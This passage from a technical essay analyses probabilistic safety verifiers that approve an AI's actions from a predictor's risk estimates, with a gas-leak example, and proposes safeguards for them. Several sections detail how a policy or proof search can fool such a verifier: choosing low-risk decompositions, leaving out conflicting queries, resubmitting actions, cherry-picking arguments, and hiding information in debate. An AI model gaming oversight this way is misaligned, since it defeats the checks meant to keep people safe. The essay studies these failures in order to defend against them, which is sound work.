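The random updates produce a distribution that matches neither of the predictor's conditionals. *Closed-Form Learning of Markov Networks from Dependency Networks* (2012) notes that this can happen when a dependency network is inconsistent. If the verifier sets the leak to "occurred" and redraws only the alarm, it gets 0.08 again instead of 0.14. To stay coherent, it has to calculate every answer from the same set of recorded samples.

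*Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (Takabatake and Akaho, 2026) proves an upper bound on the error from random updates. On average, the conditionals of the resulting distribution are no further from the correct ones, in relative entropy, than the learned conditionals were. On four test datasets, with the training data treated as the truth, the measured distance was 75 to 100 percent of the bound.

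This guarantee is weak for rare harms because the average weights each situation by its probability, so a large error about an unlikely situation barely affects the average. Small errors in the conditionals can also cause large errors in the joint distribution, as Takabatake and Akaho acknowledge. Suppose each of two alarms fails with probability 0.999 if the other has failed and 0.001 if the other works. In the long run, each alarm is broken half the time. If the predictor gives 0.0001 instead of 0.001, that share falls to 9 percent.

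### Building the distribution with a language model

Two recent systems assemble a distribution from a language model's judgments. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build a Bayesian network for a decision with two possible outcomes, such as whether to put a charging station at a given location. The language model lists relevant factors and their possible values, then rates how likely an outcome is for 128 random combinations of these values, on a seven-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". BIRD converts the ratings into probabilities and fits one parameter for each factor value.

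BIRD converts the parameter of each factor value present to odds, then multiplies these to get the odds of the outcome. Two factors at 0.75 give odds of 3 × 3 = 9, or a probability of 0.90, and a third factor at 0.25 brings the probability back to 0.75. To answer a question about a particular location, the language model infers factor values from the description. BIRD then averages over the remaining factors, weighting each of their values equally.

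Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on 350 pairs of conditions that favoured the same outcome. Human judges had labelled which condition in each pair favoured it more strongly, or labelled the two as equal. BIRD estimated a probability for each condition separately, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.59. GPT-4 scored 0.29 when it reasoned step by step and stated probabilities, slightly below the 0.33 expected from random guessing. It scored 0.54 when it saw both conditions together and only had to compare them, so it had much of its difficulty in producing probabilities that could be compared across conditions.

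BIRD's advantage was smaller on ordinary decisions. It beat step-by-step reasoning by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points on three benchmarks with Llama-3.1-70B, but with Llama-2-70B it was ahead on one and behind on two. These comparisons exclude cases where BIRD returned "unknown" because it couldn't match the condition to any factor.

BIRD's defaults would be unsuitable for a harm bound. Its formula assumes each outcome starts at 50 percent. If a description didn't mention whether a relief valve was corroded, BIRD would treat corrosion as 50 percent likely even if only 2 percent of valves were corroded. It also converts "very unlikely" into a probability of zero. Within one scenario, its answers come from a single distribution, but BIRD builds a new network for each scenario, and nothing makes the networks consistent with each other.

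*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) applies Gibbs sampling to a language model. The prompt describes all the variables except one and gives their current values in random order, and the model generates a new value for the missing one. The software then chooses another variable at random and repeats the process. Choi and colleagues recognize that the model's conditionals may not fit any joint distribution, and they describe the long-run result as a compromise among them. The builders could instead choose another compromise, such as the joint distribution whose conditionals are closest to the model's.

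In one test, the variables were the truth values of 64 proposed answers to 16 questions, and Gibbs sampling redrew them repeatedly, which was meant to make the judgments fit together. On grade-school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B judged 53.3 percent of the answers correctly when it took them one at a time, 79.2 percent in a single pass through all 64 in random order, and 88.8 percent with Gibbs sampling. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gibbs sampling improved on a single pass by less, from 72.0 to 74.4 percent. With only four answers at a time, it slightly reduced the accuracy of a larger model, OLMo-3-32B, on TruthfulQA.

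These gains are in accuracy on yes-or-no judgments, but a harm bound needs accurate small probabilities. The method also needs many runs of the model for each independent sample, and estimating the probability of a rare harm takes many samples. Choi and colleagues chose the number of rounds by rule of thumb and did not formally test whether the sampler had converged. If it hadn't, the recorded samples would still be coherent, but the estimated probability of harm could depend on the sampler's starting values.

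## Treat every answer as a constraint and compute the worst case

To build one joint distribution from a predictor's answers, developers have to fill in much that the answers don't specify, and their choices affect the resulting probability of harm. Probability logic avoids those choices by treating each answer as a constraint and computing the highest probability of harm under any distribution that satisfies all of them. The verifier doesn't have to choose a decomposition, and the order of the queries makes no difference.

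George Boole posed the underlying problem in 1854, which is to find the probability of an event given the probabilities of other events connected with it. Boole recognized that the answer is usually a range, as Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig recount in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*. In 1965 Theodore Hailperin showed that the ends of this range can be found with linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Nils Nilsson introduced Boole's problem to AI researchers in 1986.

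### The linear program

The gas company's two events, a leak and an alarm failure, can combine in four ways, called atoms. Each atom has an unknown probability:

- x₁: a leak and a failed alarm, which is the harm event H
- x₂: a leak and a working alarm
- x₃: no leak and a failed alarm
- x₄: no leak and a working alarm

These numbers can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The predictor's answer of 0.10 for a leak becomes the equation x₁ + x₂ = 0.10, and its answer of 0.04 for an alarm failure becomes x₁ + x₃ = 0.04. The program finds the largest possible x₁, which is 0.04, the worst case, in which the alarm fails only during leaks. The smallest possible x₁ is 0, if the alarm never fails during a leak.

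For two events there are simple formulas for these limits, the Boole–Fréchet bounds:

- max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))
- max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

The upper limit for "A or B" is the union bound. Maurice Fréchet showed that the limits for a union are the tightest possible when only the individual probabilities are known (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026, *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*).

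Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, derives the tightest possible bounds on the probability that at least k of n events happen. Suppose an accident requires at least two of three safeguards to fail, and their failure probabilities are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The accident's highest possible probability is half the sum, 0.045, which occurs if exactly two safeguards fail whenever any do. If the safeguards failed independently, the probability would be only about 0.0026. A worst-case bound can be very loose, and the verifier needs further answers, such as how often two safeguards fail together, to tighten it.

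Conditional answers fit into the same program. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.08 to an alarm failure given a leak, which becomes the constraint x₁ = 0.08 × (x₁ + x₂). Since the predictor also assigns 0.10 to a leak, x₁ must be 0.008. R-universe's *Probability bounds of logical expressions* documents inferP(), a function that computes such limits from conditional probabilities.

The answers can also be ranges. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, which Walley developed in detail, the range that the answers imply for a new event is called their natural extension. *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008) describes it as the least that anyone who accepts the given limits must also accept to stay coherent.

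In one example from Walley and colleagues, three football teams play each other once. Someone assigns a probability to each of the 27 combinations of results, but the results don't always determine the winner, because goals or a random draw may decide it when points are level. The 27 probabilities therefore imply only that team X wins the tournament with a probability between 0.325 and 0.53. The person then adds rough ranges for X's chances in the five undecided combinations, including a range of 0 to 1 for the one in which every match is drawn. This narrows the limits to about 0.396 and 0.495. A verifier could use a predictor's vague answers in the same way, without forcing it to give exact numbers.

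### Conditions that may have probability zero

A conditional answer such as P(A | C) = 0.9 is usually translated into the constraint P(A and C) = 0.9 × P(C), which holds automatically if C has probability zero. This is dangerous because it can hide a contradiction. Suppose the predictor gives both harm and no harm a probability of 0.9 given a flood. The program can satisfy both constraints by setting the probability of a flood to zero. If harm requires a flood, the computed maximum probability of harm is then also zero.

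If the predictor also gives floods a positive probability, the program finds the contradiction. Otherwise the verifier needs a stricter test. *Probabilistic entailment in the setting of coherence* (2013) gives a procedure that solves the system, sets aside the answers whose conditions must have probability zero, and rechecks those answers separately. Walley and colleagues give algorithms that work even when conditions may have probability zero, and in most applications these need only one linear program.

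### The worst case is also the lowest proof

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimum if a solution exists. Here the dual is a search over proofs. Each proof is a linear inequality that holds whatever happens, and substituting the predictor's answers into it gives a numerical bound. The highest probability of harm that fits the answers equals the lowest of these bounds.

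So the worst-case method does search over decompositions and keep the lowest bound, which is legitimate if some distribution fits all the answers.

With incoherent answers, the same search can produce absurd bounds. Let H be 1 if the harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and let S be the number of sites that have both a leak and a failed alarm. H is never greater than S, so H ≤ 2S − H. The predictor's site answers add up to 0.006, and its direct answer is 0.015, so this inequality gives an upper bound on the probability of harm of 2 × 0.006 − 0.015 = −0.003. Using H ≤ 3S − 2H instead lowers the bound to −0.012, and continuing the pattern with larger multiples lowers it without limit.

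A verifier must therefore check that a solution exists before it relies on a bound. It could block the action whenever there is no solution, but it would then block almost every action, because real predictors are rarely exactly coherent. The alternative is to allow for small errors in the answers.

### How much slack the answers need

With a slack of δ, each answer becomes a range that extends δ above and below it. The gas company's direct answer requires H to be at least 0.015 − δ, and the three site answers require it to be at most 0.006 + 3δ. The two limits are equal when δ is 0.00225, which makes H 0.01275.

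In the dual, the slack also adds δ to the bound for each unit of weight a proof puts on an answer, so a union bound over fifty parts increases by 50δ. This removes some of the advantage of decompositions that combine many small answers.

Adding both chain-rule orders raises the least slack to the 0.0167 found earlier, which puts H at about 0.0113. A conditional answer gives linear constraints for any fixed δ, but not if δ is also unknown, so the software can try different values of δ and solve one linear program for each.

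The earlier objection to absolute slack for rare events applies here. A slack of 0.0167 is larger than the resulting probability of harm. It would let the predictor's answer of 0.001 for the third site be too low by a factor of almost 18, while the answer of 0.50 for a leak given an alarm failure could be wrong by only about 3 percent of its value.

As with the stock-return forecasts, the least slack equals the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, provided the events are unconditional. At the predictor's prices, an opponent can sell a ticket on H for 0.015 and buy one ticket on each site for a total of 0.006. If H occurs, at least one site ticket pays 1, which covers the payout on H. The opponent keeps at least 0.009, or 0.00225 for each of the four tickets, which equals the least slack.

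To see why the two are equal, suppose some distribution is within δ of every answer. Under that distribution, no ticket is mispriced by more than δ, so the opponent's expected profit is at most δ per unit staked, and the guaranteed profit can't be larger than that. Conversely, Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to show that if no opponent can guarantee more than δ per unit staked, some distribution is within δ of every answer.

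This equality does not hold when some answers are conditional. A bet on an alarm failure given a leak is cancelled if there is no leak, so an error in the answer affects the profit only when a leak occurs. With all twelve of the gas company's answers, the largest guaranteed profit is about 0.0047 per unit staked, much less than the slack of 0.0167. The distribution that limits the profit to this amount gives H a probability of 0.0130.

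The verifier could also limit relative errors by requiring each correct probability to be within some factor of the model's answer. The smallest factor that allows consistent probabilities is about 1.58, because dividing the direct answer by it and multiplying the site total by it makes the two equal.

| How the verifier measures slack | Least slack for all twelve answers | Figure for H | Verdict at 1 percent |
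|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error in each answer | 0.0167 | 0.0113 | Block |
| Guaranteed profit per unit staked | 0.0047 | 0.0130 | Block |
| Error in each answer as a factor | 1.58 | 0.0095 | Allow |

The verdict depends on how the verifier measures error, although relative error seemed the better measure for rare harms. With the minimum slack, H has only one possible value in each row, and that value is a compromise between conflicting answers, not a worst case. If the verifier allowed a factor of 1.67 instead of 1.58, H could reach 1 percent, and the action would no longer pass comfortably. The verifier therefore needs more than the minimum slack, but it can't determine how much more from the answers alone.

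*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures conflicts by the profit available in a market with logarithmic prices, which is more sensitive near 0 and 1. A check fails if the profit is at least 0.01, the amount for answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a question and its negation. A serious conflict about a rare harm can still pass this check. If a predictor gave H a probability of 0.008 and "not H" a probability of 0.98, the profit would be about 0.0027.

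Correcting only the answers in a minimal conflict can leave the full set inconsistent. De Bona and Finger (2014) give an example in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*. Suppose a predictor answers 0.51 for "a leak and a failed alarm", 0.50 for "a leak and a working alarm" and 0.80 for "a leak". The only minimal conflict is between 0.51 and 0.50, which add up to more than 1. Lowering 0.51 to 0.50 resolves it, but a leak is then certain, which contradicts the answer of 0.80. De Bona and Finger prove that no continuous measure of inconsistency can ignore answers outside the minimal conflicts and still be zero exactly when the answers are consistent.

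### Repairing the answers

Software can also replace the predictor's answers with the nearest coherent ones and then use the repaired answer for H. As with the stock-return forecasts, this lowers the total squared error whatever happens. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves more generally that every incoherent set of answers has a coherent replacement with a lower total penalty in every outcome.

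The penalty can be any continuous proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating their honest probabilities. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The total penalty is the sum of the scores for all the events. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

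For the Brier score, the proof is geometric. The coherent sets of answers form a convex region whose corners are the possible outcomes. Moving an incoherent set of answers to the nearest point in this region brings it closer to every corner, so the total squared error falls in every outcome.

The gas company's answers show why this doesn't protect the estimate of harm. Projection lowers the direct answer from 0.015 to 0.01275 and raises each site answer by 0.00225. Suppose a leak and alarm failure occur at the second site only. The penalty for that site falls by 0.00448, but the penalty for H rises by 0.00444 and those for the other two sites rise by about 0.00002 together. The total falls by 0.00002, as the theorem guarantees, but the estimate of harm is worse. A verifier that only compares H with a threshold doesn't benefit from the better answer for the second site.

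The repaired figure also depends on the scoring rule. Under logarithmic loss, the nearest coherent answers put H at about 0.0095, so the action passes, but the Brier repair would block it. Each repair lowers the total penalty under its own scoring rule in every outcome, and the theorem is no reason to prefer either one for this decision.

Projection can work well. In the earlier rounding example, the predictor gave H a probability of 0.04 but rounded the probability of each of H's fifty parts to zero. Projection raises each part's probability by 0.00078 and lowers H's by the same amount, to 0.0392, which is almost correct.

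But the result depends on which queries are included. Suppose the predictor gives H a probability of 0.015, and the verifier also queries three logically equivalent statements and gets 0.005 each time. Projection with the Brier score replaces all four answers with their average, 0.0075. If the direct answer was right, including the other three makes the estimate half what it should be.

The evidence from language models is also mixed. In a test by Dragonevskiy, projection made a model's answers more accurate for statements and their negations but less accurate for paraphrased questions. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that queries a model about related events and uses conflicts among the answers to adjust its forecasts. With 2024 models, the adjustments made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the forecaster used but not on other checks, and did not make them more accurate.

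### Choosing which questions to ask

Once the verifier has fixed the slack, each further query either lowers the upper bound or leaves it unchanged, because a new constraint can only rule out distributions. If every answer is within the slack, the reduced upper bound is valid. If some answers are further off, a search can find one that is too low, and the constraint from that answer can rule out the correct probability of harm.

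Suppose the gas company's verifier sets the slack at 0.002. Using only the leak-first answers, it finds that H is at most 0.102 × 0.082, or about 0.0084, and allows the action. If it also used the alarm-first answers, H would have to be at least 0.038 × 0.498, or about 0.019, so no distribution would fit. A search for approval would therefore favor questions that lower the bound over questions that expose a conflict. Blocking the action whenever no distribution fits offers little protection if the search can determine which questions are left out.

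Recalculating the least slack after each query doesn't solve the problem. With the direct and site answers, H is 0.01275 and the verifier blocks the action. Adding the leak-first answers raises the least slack to 0.0059 and lowers H to 0.0091, so the action passes. Adding the alarm-first answers raises H again, to 0.0113, and the verifier blocks the action. A search could stop after the leak-first answers and return 0.0091 as the worst case over all the queries it had made.

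### Too many atoms

The list of atoms, like a full probability table, can double in length with each added event. Finger (2019) explains in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* that if k answers are coherent, some distribution that fits them gives positive probability to at most k + 1 atoms. A short list of atoms is therefore enough to prove coherence, but finding that list can be hard because deciding coherence is NP-complete.

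Computing the worst case can be hard even when the answers are known to be coherent. Kaski and colleagues prove that finding the highest possible probability of a union is NP-hard, even if the answers cover only single events and pairs of events. A gas company with many sites might have this information.

One method, column generation, starts with a few atoms and repeatedly adds one that improves the solution. Finger describes a version that finds each new atom with a solver for logical formulas. This can make large problems manageable, but if a maximization stops early, its result may be too low, because an atom not yet added could allow a higher probability of harm.

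Local relaxations err in the opposite direction. Instead of one distribution over all the events, the software keeps a small distribution for each group of, say, three events, and requires these distributions to agree wherever groups overlap. Thirty events form 4,060 groups of three, and with eight atoms each this gives 32,480 unknowns, which an ordinary solver can handle. Every joint distribution over all the events satisfies these requirements, so the highest probability of harm under the relaxation is never below the true maximum, though it may be well above it.

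A relaxation can still miss incoherence, as other checks on small groups can. In an example from Finger, a doctor hypothesizes that everyone with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, and data show that each gene occurs in 60 percent of patients. The hypothesis implies that every patient has at least one gene from any pair. Each pair passes this test, because two genes at 60 percent each can together cover all the patients. But patients have only 1.8 of the genes on average, and the hypothesis requires at least 2. A verifier that checked two genes at a time would report a bound even though no distribution fits both the hypothesis and the data.

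Dragonevskiy describes these partial checks as bets by bounded traders, who can bet only on small groups of statements that a logical rule connects, such as a statement and its negation. The most these traders can guarantee per unit staked equals the largest slack that any one group needs. This amount never falls as the permitted groups grow, and it equals the full measure once a group can include every statement.

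In the gene example, a trader who can bet on only two genes and the rule connecting them cannot guarantee a profit, but one who can bet on all six statements (three about single genes and three about pairs) can guarantee 1/30 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy also proves that moving answers to the nearest point that satisfies the local checks lowers their total squared error in every outcome, even if the adjusted answers remain incoherent overall.

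### Long arguments

A verifier may receive a long argument that an action is safe, where each step uses the previous conclusion and some extra premises. In classical probability logic, the doubt about a conclusion (one minus its probability) is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. Dragonevskiy extends this result to slightly incoherent answers.

Suppose each step uses at most m extra premises, each with a doubt of at most ε, and the predictor's doubt about the step's conclusion exceeds the classical limit by at most δ. After n steps, the doubt about the final conclusion is at most the initial doubt plus n(mε + δ). If the initial doubt is 0.001, each step uses one extra premise with a doubt of 0.0005, and δ is 0.0001, the final doubt is at most 0.007 after ten steps and 0.013 after twenty. With a threshold of 1 percent, the verifier could accept the ten-step argument but not the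 twenty-step one.

Errors therefore add up along the argument instead of multiplying. But the theorem limits the predictor's uncertainty about the conclusion, not the actual risk, and δ has to hold for every step the argument uses.

Dragonevskiy adds that a trader can profit when a conclusion's probability is too high given its premises. This is true only if other answers put an upper limit on that probability. A conclusion can properly be more probable than the premises of one argument for it, because it may also be true for other reasons.

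Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the idea of bounded traders to a reasoner that thinks for an unlimited time. Each day, the reasoner updates its probabilities for logical statements, and traders bet against them using strategies that run in polynomial time. The reasoner satisfies the standard if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its probabilities then converge to coherent ones.

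This shows that a reasoner can approach coherence without recognizing every logical truth from the start. But the guarantee doesn't limit how incoherent the probabilities may be on a particular day, and traders can still make limited profits along the way. A logical inductor could still give the gas company figures of 0.008 and 0.020 for the same harm on the day the controller proposes to raise the pressure.

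## Take the choice of decomposition away from the optimizer

When the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.35 in log-odds, a single decomposition almost never lets a 3 percent risk pass, but about half of searches through a thousand decompositions find one that does. Since the predictor is equally incoherent in both cases, the main danger seems to be letting the optimizer, meaning the policy or proof search that needs approval, choose the decomposition. Developers could instead fix the decomposition in advance, draw it at random, use the highest risk estimate from several decompositions, or let an opponent contest the choice.

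### Fix the decomposition in advance

Developers can write a standard decomposition for each kind of harm before anyone sees the predictor's answers. It has to specify the wording of each question, the latent variables, the number of samples and whether anyone may repeat a query, because a search could exploit any of these left open.

A fixed standard stops the optimizer from searching over decompositions and gives auditors a single procedure to compare with accident records. But choosing the gas company's leak-first route in advance doesn't make its estimate more accurate, and a standard that understates a risk will do so every time it is used.

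A policy that can't choose the decomposition can still search for actions whose risk the standard decomposition underestimates. Suppose it can choose among a thousand plans that each carry a 3 percent risk, and the errors in their risk estimates are independent. The chance that the standard decomposition puts at least one plan below 1 percent is again about half. The policy may also learn during training which kinds of risk the standard decomposition underestimates, such as dangers split into parts small enough to round to zero.

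The main drawback is inflexibility. A decomposition written for leaks may have no branch for a cyberattack on the alarm system, so developers will have to revise it. If they revise it because it blocked an action they wanted, they are again choosing a decomposition for its result, so a revision should apply only to later actions.

### Draw the decomposition at random

The verifier can instead wait until the policy has submitted an action and then draw a decomposition at random from a long list, so the policy can't tailor its plan to the one chosen. If one decomposition in 500 misses the harm altogether, a single draw has a 0.2 percent chance of picking a faulty one.

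Choosing the decomposition at random stops the optimizer from selecting a favorable one, but it doesn't remove the persistent incoherence. The gas company's five routes still give different estimates, and since two of them allow the action, a uniform draw allows it 40 percent of the time. If the controller could resubmit the action for a new draw after each refusal, the action would pass within five attempts 92 percent of the time. The verifier therefore has to reuse the original draw whenever the controller resubmits an action or a close copy of it, which requires a rule for what counts as a close copy.

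Averaging over many randomly drawn routes makes the verdict more stable. If the errors are independent, the average log-odds of a hundred routes has a standard deviation of 0.035. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25, and adding more routes hardly reduces it. Averaging a hundred routes also takes at least a hundred times as many queries as a single direct answer.

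### Take the highest figure

A verifier that takes the highest of several risk estimates tends to overstate the action's risk. With a hundred independent routes and σ at 0.35, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.88 in log-odds on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.4. A 0.5 percent risk is then reported as about 1.2 percent, which is over the 1 percent threshold, so the verifier blocks a safe action. The effective threshold is about 0.4 percent.

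| Figure the verifier uses | How often a 3 percent risk passes | How often the verifier blocks a 0.5 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 100 routes | 7 percent | Almost never |
| One route, fixed or random | 0.07 percent | 2 percent |
| Average log-odds of 100 routes | Almost never | Almost never |
| Highest of 100 routes | Almost never | 90 percent |

The average does best here because the errors in the table are assumed to be independent, so they cancel. It does badly when only a few routes reveal a hazard. Suppose 99 routes put the risk at 0.5 percent, and one that considers a corroded valve puts it at 20 percent. A verifier that uses the average, about 0.7 percent, lets the action pass, while one that uses the highest figure blocks it.

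Even the highest figure is too low if every route omits corrosion. Using the highest figure also offers little protection if the optimizer supplies the list of routes, because the list could then be a hundred close copies of one route that gives a low figure.

The rule makes sense only for routes that would give exactly the same probability if the predictor were coherent, such as the two orders of the chain rule. If a verifier instead took the highest of all valid upper bounds, it would penalize an action merely because someone had listed a loose bound, such as the gas company's 0.04 for an alarm failure.

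### Audited choices in Scientist AI

Scientist AI requires explicit, audited criteria for every selection that the software around the Predictor makes. Bengio and colleagues accept criteria such as the Predictor's estimates of harm, the training loss, calibration on the fixed dataset and scores on fixed tests.

As written, this requirement doesn't cover the Explainer's choice of latent statements. Bengio and colleagues count an answer averaged over those statements as the Predictor's own, so the choice happens inside the Predictor. The ban on rewarding consequences still constrains this choice. Also, if a query involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. For example, if someone writes in a maintenance report that a valve is sound, "the valve is sound" must be one of them. But if nobody has written about the valve, the Explainer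 may leave that statement out.

The system can return the latent statements along with its answer, so auditors could at least check which decomposition it used.

The requirement does apply if the surrounding software runs the Explainer several times and picks one result, but an explicit criterion can still be a bad one. "Stop when the estimate falls below 1 percent" is explicit and easy to audit, yet it recreates the proof search. Preferring the lower estimate of harm is reasonable when choosing between two outputs, but not when choosing between two decompositions of the same output's risk. Bengio and colleagues present the requirement as sufficient for their own analysis and leave a fuller account of acceptable software to future work. Developers could add a rule against selecting latent statements by the harm estimate they produce.

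### Let an opponent choose too

An opponent is a second model trained to find decompositions that raise the estimate. It is most useful when it finds a hazard that the first model left out, such as the corroded valve.

The verifier must still combine the two sides' figures into one. If it takes the highest, an opponent that searches a thousand routes can make a 0.5 percent risk look like 1.5 percent. If it averages the two sides' log-odds, the effects of selection cancel, provided that both sides search equally hard and errors are as likely to be high as low. If the policy tries a thousand routes and the opponent only ten, a 3 percent risk comes out at 2.2 percent. The method therefore needs an opponent about as capable as the policy, and running one takes roughly as much compute as running the policy.

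### Prover-estimator debate

Researchers who work on AI debate study how to reward the debaters so that the truth wins. In the version Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. One debater splits a claim into subclaims, the other picks one to attack, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the person to settle.

A dishonest debater can exploit its control over how a claim is split. Suppose it asserts that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors may be infeasible. The debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. Its opponent knows that one of these assertions is false but can't tell which. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

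Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the opponent's task. One model, the prover, still chooses how to split the claim, but the other, the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to the parts. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
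2. The prover bets that this probability is too high or too low, or makes no bet. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over which subclaims are true. Software draws one combination from it and works out whether the original claim would then be true, which counts as 1 or 0. The prover wins or loses the difference between this result and the earlier probability.
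4. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with, and the estimator's probability for it carries over to the next round.
5. In the last round, human judgment decides the result.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.6, and the prover bets that this is too low. If the estimator's distribution over the subclaims makes the claim true with probability 0.8, the prover wins 0.2 on average, multiplied by a weight that grows each round. The prover therefore gains from gaps between the estimator's direct and decomposed answers if it can predict their direction.

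In the prime number example, the estimator can answer that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. This fits its initial view that the number isn't prime, and it gives each range a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. The prover can't locate the flaw either, so if it picks a range and bets that 90 percent is too low, it wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which means it breaks even.

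The main theorem has two parts. It uses a number ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts, and a depth d, the number of times the argument splits.

- Completeness: an honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator, on nearly all questions.
- Soundness: for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to the share of questions it answers correctly, divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small allowance. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover.

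When ρ is 4 and d is 2, the honest prover earns at least 0.0156. A prover that answers 60 percent of questions correctly earns at most about 0.0094 plus the allowance, so training should favour correct answers.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. The original paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three additional authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

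Only completeness requires stability, so if an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject a true claim but remains sound. This limitation matters for safety arguments because they often need every branch to be harmless. In that case, the union bound gives a ρ equal to the number of branches, and the protocol loses its advantage over examining the whole argument. Splitting a claim into more subclaims also raises the bound on the estimator's computation, which grows with 2³ᑫ for q subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

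The theorem lets the prover choose the decomposition but gives it no average gain from misleading choices. It doesn't bound harm. It covers yes-or-no questions whose arguments end in steps that people can judge. Its averages assume a fixed distribution of questions, whereas a policy seeking approval chooses which actions to submit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, under further conditions, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. If ε is 0.01, that is more than 95 percent, but the errors could still include many dangerous actions.

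The soundness proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by gradient descent using the true answers, which would take too much computation to obtain, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that debaters might hide information in the subclaims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly points out that honest debaters who follow the rules can still disclose undesirable information through the transcript.

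### Estimates that depend on the arguments

The Alignment Research Center has studied a related problem in mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of its value. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a valid proof before it returns a verdict, the estimator always returns a number, and further arguments can change it.

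By default, it treats two things as independent until an argument connects them. For the gas company, it would multiply the probability of a leak, 0.10, by the probability of an alarm failure, 0.04, to get 0.004. An argument that leaking gas damages the alarm's wiring would then raise that estimate.

For any fixed set of arguments, Christiano and colleagues want the estimate for a sum to equal the sum of the estimates for its parts, and the order of the arguments shouldn't matter. They knew of no estimator that met all their conditions. Even one that did would give different estimates for different sets of arguments, so someone who chooses the arguments could still steer the estimate.

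*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how far selecting arguments can move an estimate. The estimator is asked for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Without any calculations, it treats each digit as 4.5, for a total of 90. Each argument proves the value of one digit, and with all twenty the estimate is 78, which is correct. But nine of the digits are 5 or more, and presenting only those nine proofs would raise the estimate to 109.5. Presenting only the other eleven would lower it to 58.5, even though all twenty proofs are valid.

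Hearing both sides doesn't always help either. In a small version of a counterexample from the 2022 paper, a quantity is the sum of 300 terms, of which 100 equal 2 and 200 equal −1. The correct total is 0, and the estimator counts any term it hasn't seen as 0. If two debaters take turns and each reveals 50 terms, the estimate is 100 − 50 = 50. The debater arguing for a high total has an advantage because each term it reveals moves the estimate twice as far. In the full version, which has infinitely many terms, the estimate grows without limit although the correct total is finite.

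Christiano and colleagues conclude that a robust estimate must account for how the arguments were selected. If an argument is the strongest that a search could find, the absence of a stronger one is also evidence. A verifier could apply this idea to decompositions. If a record showed that 0.98 percent was the lowest of a thousand independent figures with σ = 0.35, the verifier could add back the expected error of 1.13 log-odds and get 3 percent. If the record listed only ten of those attempts, the correction would give 1.7 percent. The method therefore requires a reliable record of the attempts and a good estimate of σ.

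The 2022 paper suggests that cherry-picking may cause severe problems only for badly behaved quantities, such as sums whose positive and negative parts are both infinite. The 2024 paper still lists cherry-picking as an open problem. One partial remedy, surprise accounting, penalizes an argument for each computation it presents. This favours short explanations over long lists of selected terms, but the estimator could still be misled.

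Combining several honest arguments is hard too. The permanent of a two-by-two table is the sum of its two diagonal products, so for a table with rows (4, 1) and (2, 1) it is 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues describe three ways to estimate a permanent, using the row totals, the column totals or the grand total. For this table, the estimates are 7.5, 6 and 8. One natural way to combine such estimates can produce a negative number even when no entry in the table is negative. Another way avoids negative results, but its errors don't average to zero.

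One intended use of heuristic estimators is to estimate how often a neural network does something catastrophic when the behaviour is too rare for random testing to find. A verifier could use that estimate, but nobody has yet built an estimator that combines arguments reliably and resists cherry-picking.

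## What measurements of language models show

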